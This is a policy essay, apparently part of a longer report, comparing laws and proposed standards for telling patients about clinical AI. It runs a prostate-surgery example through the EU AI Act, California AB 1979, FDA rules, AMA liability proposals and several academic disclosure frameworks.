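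The EU's AI Act will require developers to give hospitals more information. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must cover its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. A doctor could use these figures to answer a patient who asks how often the system is wrong for people like him. For systems that are medical devices, however, these requirements may not apply until August 2028.

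Article 14 also depends on a capable person at the hospital. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is unlikely to be enough, since even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment. Santangelo and colleagues argue that a doctor needs competence, time, information, authority and an effective alternative before she can really control a system. A doctor with five minutes per patient and no access to the original images can hardly use her right to override the software.

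Article 26 requires hospitals to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the man in the prostate case waited a year to see whether his continence returned before complaining, the hospital might lawfully have deleted the logs, which would make it harder for him to prove what the software recommended.

### Whether the doctor can judge for herself

California's AB 1979 will require hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that a provider whose care is informed by AI "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" (final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027, along with SB 503.

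The April version of the bill was stricter than the final law. As the Medical Board of California described it in May, that version required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output, and that a professional actually exercised independent judgement when approving one. The doctor who recommended surgery only because the software did would have put her hospital in breach. Under the final law, the hospital may have complied if it left her free to disagree. In the prostate case as Cohen describes it, the final law would help most if the hospital had made her justify every departure from the software's advice.

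The Medical Board of California quotes Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, as saying that having a human involved is "not a panacea". She cited an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate, even though they were free to ignore it. The bill protects the same freedom, so it cannot by itself prevent such mistakes.

The law also forbids hospitals to let AI independently perform any clinical function reserved for licensed professionals. It is unclear how this applies to IDx-DR, which reads the photograph without a clinician. A court might hold that the doctor makes the decision because she orders the test and acts on the result, or that the software performs the part that requires a licence.

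Utah is testing how much of the professional's role software can take over. In a pilot programme described by Tanner, an AI system from Doctronic helps renew existing prescriptions. A licensed practitioner still authorises every request in the current phase. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme, partly because it thinks a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. If the practitioner only approves the software's answer, the patient gets a renewal that a professional has signed without making that assessment.

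US device law depends most directly on whether the professional can understand the software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, so FDA does not review it. To be exempt, the software must give recommendations to a health professional, work from medical information rather than analyse images or signals, and let her independently review the basis for its recommendations so that she does not rely primarily on the software. IDx-DR cannot qualify because it analyses images. The software in the prostate case works from a health record, so it could qualify if the doctor could review the basis for its advice.

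It is sensible to divide the work by whether the doctor can check the software's recommendation. If she can, she protects the patient, and if she cannot, FDA should examine the product first. In its guidance on this test, revised in January 2026, FDA recommends that makers describe the software's method, data and validation in plain language so that the professional can evaluate its recommendations.

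It is unclear what counts as the basis for a recommendation. Suppose a language model recommends surgery and writes a page of reasons that cite clinical guidelines. The doctor can look up the guidelines and decide whether they support surgery for this man. If the basis is whatever led the model to its answer, she cannot review it, because written reasoning often leaves out what influenced the result. If the basis is the medical argument, she can review it, but a maker could then avoid FDA review by adding fluent reasons to an opaque system. Giving a doctor reasons to read is also weak evidence that she has checked them. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists accepted correct diagnoses just as readily when the explanation was wrong.

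The FDA may come to rely less on the doctor's review, at least for generative AI. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a discussion paper the agency published in August 2026 on regulating generative AI tools according to their risk. The agency would consider how autonomously a tool works and what errors it could make, and would pay particular attention to tools that take clinical action. Randi Seigel, a lawyer Horowitz interviewed, thinks it is too early to know what rules will follow.

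## Proposed standards compared on the same case

Most current disclosure laws require doctors to say that they use AI but don't specify what else they should tell patients. Lawyers, ethicists and medical organisations have proposed fuller standards. Some would specify when doctors should mention AI and how much they should say about it. Others would put the burden on the companies that make the software or the hospitals that buy it.

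The proposals are easiest to compare on three versions of the prostate case. In all three, the doctor cannot explain how the software reached its recommendation. In the first, she decides on surgery herself and then finds that the software also recommends it. In the second, she has no view of her own and follows software that did well in good trials on men like her patient. In the third, she follows software that nobody has properly tested.

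### Acknowledging that AI shaped the advice

Under the Algorithmic Disclosure Rule that Lee Rodriguez proposes in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a doctor must acknowledge AI once it is more than a background tool and meaningfully influences her judgement. She does not have to explain the technology, let the patient veto it, or offer him care without it. A doctor who defers to the software could comply by saying, "A computer system recommended surgery, and I am following its advice."

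Rodriguez bases the rule on patients' right to know "who—or what—exercised authority over their care". Professional guidance, hospital policies, product labels and patient decision aids could all help put the rule into practice.

The trigger can be hard to apply. In radiology, AI may sort the waiting scans and mark suspicious areas before the radiologist has formed an opinion, so she may believe she reached a conclusion herself when the software led her to it. The doctor in the prostate case can avoid this problem by writing down her recommendation before she looks at the software's.

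A more serious objection is that the man would hear the same sentence about a well-tested system and a poorly tested one. Given the AI-use penalty, he might trust his doctor less in both cases, although only the poorly tested system justifies it. Rodriguez could reply that the rule corrects the man's false belief about whose judgement he is getting, and that he can then ask how good the software is. But he may not think to ask, and the rule could easily include a sentence about testing, which the doctor could say without explaining any technology.

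Sara Gerke prefers a sliding scale, which she calls proportionate transparency. She told Medical Economics that the more AI influences treatment decisions, the greater the doctor's duty to explain it. A doctor who had already decided on surgery would have little or nothing to explain, while one who deferred to the software would have to explain the most.

A doctor who defers to an opaque system is also the one least able to explain it, so Gerke's standard is workable only if "explain" means describing what the software contributed, who tested it and what the doctor does not know. The scale also measures the software's influence, not its quality, so the doctor has the same duty whether or not anyone has tested the system. A full explanation would at least have to say whether anyone has. Gerke concedes that there are no clear standards yet, and a doctor could reasonably ask how much explanation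 a given degree of influence requires.

### Telling patients who can act on the information

Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu think that telling patients about every AI tool is impractical and could overwhelm them and erode their trust. Under the framework they propose in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, summarised in the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, whether to tell a patient should depend on the risk that the tool will cause physical harm and on how far the patient can act on the information. Where a doctor need not mention a tool, the hospital should still be open about its use of AI in general and involve patients in overseeing it.

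Some invented numbers illustrate notice fatigue. Suppose a patient receives 20 notices about AI in a year, and one of them concerns a decision he could change. If he reads a quarter of them, he will probably miss that one. If the hospital sends only that notice, and when notices are rare he reads nine in ten, he will probably see it.

In the prostate case, bad advice could leave the man incontinent, and if he knows about the software, he can choose surveillance or consult another surgeon. Both factors favour telling him if his doctor defers to the software, especially if nobody has tested it properly. If the doctor reached her own decision first, the software adds hardly any risk. In either case, she doesn't have to explain the computation, but she must know what harm a mistake could do.

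The framework fits the two cases of deference awkwardly. Mello and colleagues designed it for tools with human oversight and left out autonomous AI because it is rare in health care, but a doctor who adopts whatever the software recommends oversees it only formally.

The second factor could also give hospitals an incentive to take choices away from patients. If a hospital builds AI into its record system so that nobody can switch it off, patients can do less about it, and the hospital has less reason to tell them. Mello and colleagues can answer that the hospital must still be open about its AI in general, so a patient could read about it and go elsewhere, but that is little help in a town with one hospital. A better answer is to ask what the patient can do about the decision rather than the software. The man with prostate cancer can refuse the operation even if he cannot stop his doctor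 from using the software.

### Matching the conversation to the system

In *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, Zhang (2026) proposes a scheme that depends on how much the system decides. China's Civil Code requires doctors to explain a patient's condition and treatment. For surgery and special examinations and treatments, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and obtain explicit consent. Chinese regulators classify medical devices by risk, but the risk class does not specify what a surgeon should say about the device.

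Courts have not supplied the missing detail. Zhang describes a patient who died of complications after robot-assisted surgery for rectal cancer in 2023. The court held the hospital 50 percent liable for its poor care without examining the robot's role. Zhang proposes sorting medical AI into four levels, each with its own duty to inform and its own rule about who is liable for harm.

| Level | Example | What the doctor tells the patient | Who answers for harm |
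|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Software that turns speech into notes | At most a routine mention | The doctor |
| Advisor | Software that analyses brain scans after a stroke | That AI was involved, that its conclusions are uncertain, and why she followed or rejected them | The doctor for her decision, the developer for defects she could not detect |
| Collaborator | An intensive-care system that suggests treatment, which a smart pump delivers once the doctor confirms it | How she and the AI reach decisions together, and what is uncertain | Increasingly the patient, if she has informed him adequately |
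| Autonomous | A highly automated surgical robot | What the AI will do by itself, which he must specifically authorise | Mainly the developer if the AI exceeds what he authorised, otherwise mainly the patient |

The prostate software is an advisor. Even a doctor who had decided on surgery herself would have to mention it, explain why she agreed with it and record her reasons. Most of the other proposals would require less, but she can do this because the reasons are her own. A doctor who defers to the software has no such reasons to give. Zhang requires her to review its advice professionally and holds her responsible if she follows it blindly and the patient is worse off. This allows little warranted reliance, since she would break the rule by deferring even if trials had shown that the software gives better advice than she does.

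The strongest objection concerns the higher levels, where responsibility moves to the patient. Suppose IDx-DR counted as autonomous and missed a patient's eye disease while doing exactly what he had authorised. The patient would be mainly responsible for the result, and the developer would be responsible only in proportion to its fault. Hatherley warned that institutions might use disclosure to shift blame, and in this case the law itself would shift it to the patient.

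Zhang could reply that the patient knew the risks, could have refused autonomous AI, and had a doctor who could take over. Those protections give the patient a choice about the system but no way to notice its mistake. The duties to inform do not depend on this liability rule, so a legislature could adopt them and leave the maker and hospital responsible.

*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) proposes three forms of communication. Disclosure is a written notice, perhaps on the hospital's website, that the patient does not have to respond to. With assent, the clinician tells the patient about the AI and uses it only if the patient agrees, much as a nurse does before inserting a drip. Informed consent includes a discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives. The hospital chooses among them based on how reliable and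 autonomous the system is, how prone its users are to automation bias, and how sensitive the data are.

Stein and colleagues admit that opacity makes meaningful consent harder, but they think reliability is a better measure of what patients need to hear. Most doctors cannot explain exactly how a CT scanner works, and they rely on its scans because the scans are reliable. The comparison is fair for reliability, but a radiologist can examine the picture a scanner produces, whereas the word "surgery" on a screen gives the doctor in the prostate case nothing to examine.

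A written notice would probably be enough if the software were reliable and she had made up her own mind. If she defers to a well-tested system, its reliability favors assent, but her deference favors informed consent, because automation bias can turn an advisory system into one that decides. Stein and colleagues also ask for informed consent when refusing a system of intermediate risk would make the patient's care more dangerous. Better software may therefore require a longer conversation, which makes sense because the patient loses more by refusing it.

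If the software were poorly tested, she would have to discuss its risks and admit that nobody knows how large they are. Any embarrassment would come from having no good reason to use the software.

The framework grew out of interviews with 20 members of patient advisory councils in one American hospital network. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average rating of 4.48 to the statement that all patients should be informed about AI in their care, but only 3.33 to a right to opt out. Most had a university degree, and nearly all were white. The interviews support giving some patients more information than others, but they could not establish how reliable a system has to be before a written notice is enough.

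Stein and colleagues also answer Mello's concern about notices that patients cannot act on. Some people value knowing about AI even if they cannot refuse it, and a general notice lets them find out without burdening everyone else. One participant thought that "one disclosure is fine per setting". Such a notice causes little fatigue, but a man who read it on a website two years ago will not connect it with advice to have his prostate removed.

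The two schemes conflict over Cohen's reverse case, in which the doctor overrules the software. Zhang would have the doctor explain why. Stein and colleagues would not, because patients expect doctors to weigh conflicting information, including the software's advice, as part of their job. This seems right if the software is poor. But if a well-tested system had recommended surveillance instead, a man about to have his prostate removed would surely want to know, just as he would if another specialist had advised against the operation.

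### Moving liability away from the doctor

In November 2026, the AMA called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Under its proposal, AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors by products they had required doctors to use.

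The AMA gives the example of AI that bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the doctor may be unable to check. Doctors also want to stop other parties from passing liability back to them by contract. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the association's framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover the other's losses, for instance if an injured patient sues.

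The performance data would be the most useful part for the doctor in the prostate case. If the maker had to publish what it knew, she could tell good software from untested software and tell her patient which kind she was using. A separate policy commits the AMA to work on standards for clinical software so that physicians get information they can "understand, evaluate, and trust". But the liability policy, as Bettelheim describes it, mainly settles who pays after an injury and does not require the doctor to pass any information on to her patient.

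A doctor whom patients cannot sue also has less reason to check the software. The AMA can fairly reply that she should not be liable for errors she could not have caught, and that makers and hospitals can do more to prevent them. That argument works when a laboratory result never appeared on her screen, but not when she gave no thought to the choice between surgery and surveillance. Much would depend on the words "as intended". If the instructions tell doctors to use their own judgement, one who simply defers has not used the software as intended and might lose her protection. Zhang's rule for advisors is clearer because it makes the developer liable when a doctor reviewed the advice and still could not have detected the defect.

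Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because flaws in opaque systems can be hard to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

Each group prefers that someone else do more, and each has a point. But a hospital can count its software's mistakes without understanding how the software works, and it knows better than the vendor what happened to its patients. AdvaMed is right that software for booking appointments needs less monitoring than software that recommends operations. Its case for the current approach is weaker, because the public summaries produced under that approach seldom include a device's sensitivity or specificity. FDA also has no authority over AI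 that does not count as a medical device.

### Testing before the patient arrives

If hospitals refused to use poorly tested software, no doctor could defer to it. Spector-Bagdady and London argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that safety, efficacy and equity have to come first. According to the Greenwall Foundation, they think it is appropriate only after that to separate the choices that need a patient's consent from those built into the way a hospital works.

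Hospitals already have guidance on how to vet AI. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, wrote some with the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes companies and health systems. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* describes an eight-step AMA programme that starts with making executives accountable and goes on to evaluating vendors and overseeing the tools. Hospitals could also decide in advance what happens when a doctor and the software disagree. The physician Kenneth Iserson, quoted by Kusterbeck, suggests that another clinician or a different AI program could review the result. Another clinician seems safer, since two programs may have learned from similar data.

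If the hospital vets the system, a doctor who cannot explain it needs to know only what the hospital approved it for and how well it performed there. But many hospitals cannot do this vetting. Cohen and his coauthors praised the Joint Commission's guidance but warned that rural hospitals may lack the expertise and resources for an independent bias audit.

This problem is worse at hospitals with few patients. Suppose a hospital advises 50 men with prostate cancer a year, and the software makes a clearly bad recommendation for 4 percent of them. The hospital has a 13 percent chance of seeing no bad recommendations in a year. If ten of the men belong to a group the auditors are interested in, the chance of seeing none in that group is 66 percent. Even a well-funded hospital of that size could easily approve software it should have rejected.

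Hospitals could pool their results, or a large centre could test the software for smaller ones. A small hospital would still need to watch for problems of its own, but it could build on those results. The patient also does not learn from vetting whose judgement he is getting.

### When no doctor reviews the result

All these proposals assume that a doctor is available to inform the patient or check the advice. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, consider places where there may be no doctor. They focus on systems that analyse a patient's data and produce a result that someone can act on without mandatory human review.

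Clinics in Tanzania use one such system, CAD4TB, to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It can work in remote places with no internet connection and nobody trained to read X-rays. In an early study there, its area under the curve was 0.84, which means it would give a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen person without it about 84 percent of the time. In Ghana, chatbots on mobile phones ask about symptoms and recommend whether to seek care, and this may be the main medical advice some people get.

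Brown and Yamoah propose three minimum standards for developers, health systems and governments. Patients should know that an autonomous system is acting on them and consent to it, a human should be able to override the result, and explanations should suit the people who receive them. They criticise the Tanzanian programmes for not telling patients that AI analysed their X-rays, how it reached its conclusion or how often it is wrong. Since no doctor stands between the AI and the patient, the clinic or the software itself has to inform the patient.

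They also acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region understand such systems. Their account of the Zambian programmes relies on validation studies and deployment documents that do not mention patients' consent. Interviews with patients would be stronger evidence.

Human review is hard to provide in these clinics, which bought the software because they had no one to read the X-rays. A right to a radiologist's opinion does little for patients if the nearest radiologist is a day's journey away, and a clinic that had to offer one to everybody might stop screening. But the clinic could limit review to disputed or borderline X-rays, and either send them to a distant specialist or test the patient's sputum instead. It could also tell everyone the software clears that it misses some cases, and that they should come back if the cough persists. A health worker can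 say this without understanding neural networks.

The prostate case falls outside the proposal if the doctor makes up her own mind. If she defers to the AI, her review is only a formality. Brown and Yamoah recognise that accountability also becomes unclear when review fails to happen "by default", so there is a good argument for extending the proposal's protection to her patient. Another doctor would then have to consider his case.

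### What the man would hear

The table applies each proposal's general terms to the three versions. The entries are inferences, and some could be argued either way.

| Proposal | Doctor agrees independently | Doctor defers to a well-tested system | Doctor defers to a poorly tested system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Disclosure Rule | Probably nothing | AI shaped the advice | AI shaped the advice |
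| Proportionate transparency | Little or nothing | A full account of the AI's role | A full account of the AI's role |
| Risk of harm and ability to act | Probably nothing | Probably that AI guided the advice | That AI guided the advice |
| Four levels (China) | AI was used, its conclusions are uncertain, and why she agrees | The same, but she has no medical reasons of her own to give | The same, but she has no medical reasons of her own to give |
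| Disclosure, assent or consent | A general written notice, if the system is reliable | A request for assent or informed consent | A request for informed consent |
| Liability protection for doctors | Nothing | Nothing, though the maker gives her its data | Nothing, though the maker must disclose the system's limits |
| Hospital vetting | Nothing from the doctor | Nothing from the doctor | The hospital should not allow this |
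| Notice and human review | Not covered | Notice and a human check, if her approval does not count as review | Notice and a human check, if her approval does not count as review |

Apart from Zhang, the proposals mostly agree that a doctor who has decided for herself needs to say little or nothing about the software. The man gets the human judgement he expects, and a longer conversation about the software might distract him from the risks of incontinence and impotence and the option of surveillance.

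They differ much more when the doctor defers to the software. Rodriguez and Gerke give the man the same protection whether or not anyone has tested the software, although testing probably matters more to his health than anything else about it. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review of AI in surgical consent, includes validation among the facts relevant to disclosure, and notes that doctors may have to say more while a technology is experimental or new. On that view, the doctor with good software might say, "I am following a system that did well in trials on men like you, but I can't tell you why it chose surgery in your case." The doctor with poor software would have to say that she does not know whether its advice is any good, which few doctors would want to say and which would lead most patients to refuse the operation.

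Hospital vetting and liability protection, by contrast, could spare many men from bad software, but a man whose doctor defers to good software would still not know that she has not considered his case. Both can easily be combined with a duty to tell him, since vetting produces the figures she would need.

### Whether he can say no

Telling the man about the software helps him most if he can act on the information. Santangelo and colleagues would respect a patient's refusal of AI where a clinically reasonable alternative exists, without unjustified delay or worse care. Stein and colleagues would let patients refuse riskier systems even if this makes their care more dangerous, just as they may already refuse an operation. Rodriguez does not promise an alternative.

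The man with prostate cancer can choose surveillance, or he can ask a specialist who has not seen the software's recommendation to consider his case. Asking his own doctor to reconsider without the software would be less useful, because she already knows its recommendation and may find it hard to disregard.

Refusing AI can also be a mistake. If good trials show that the software gives better advice than specialists, a man who insists on a purely human opinion may get a worse one, and his doctor should tell him so. If the software is poorly tested, he gives up nothing of proven value by refusing it. A doctor who mentions AI without saying how well it has been tested, and with what results, leaves him to guess whether refusing is a mistake.

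His choice means little if he cannot get or afford the alternative. If his insurer pays only for the treatment that the software recommends, he can decline surgery but may have to pay for surveillance himself. A patient who refuses IDx-DR can see an eye specialist, but perhaps only after a long wait. In a Tanzanian clinic with no radiologist, refusing the software may mean that nobody reads the X-ray. A consent form there that offered a choice between AI and a human reader would be false. The patient would be better served by being told plainly that the software is the only test available and how often it misses the disease.
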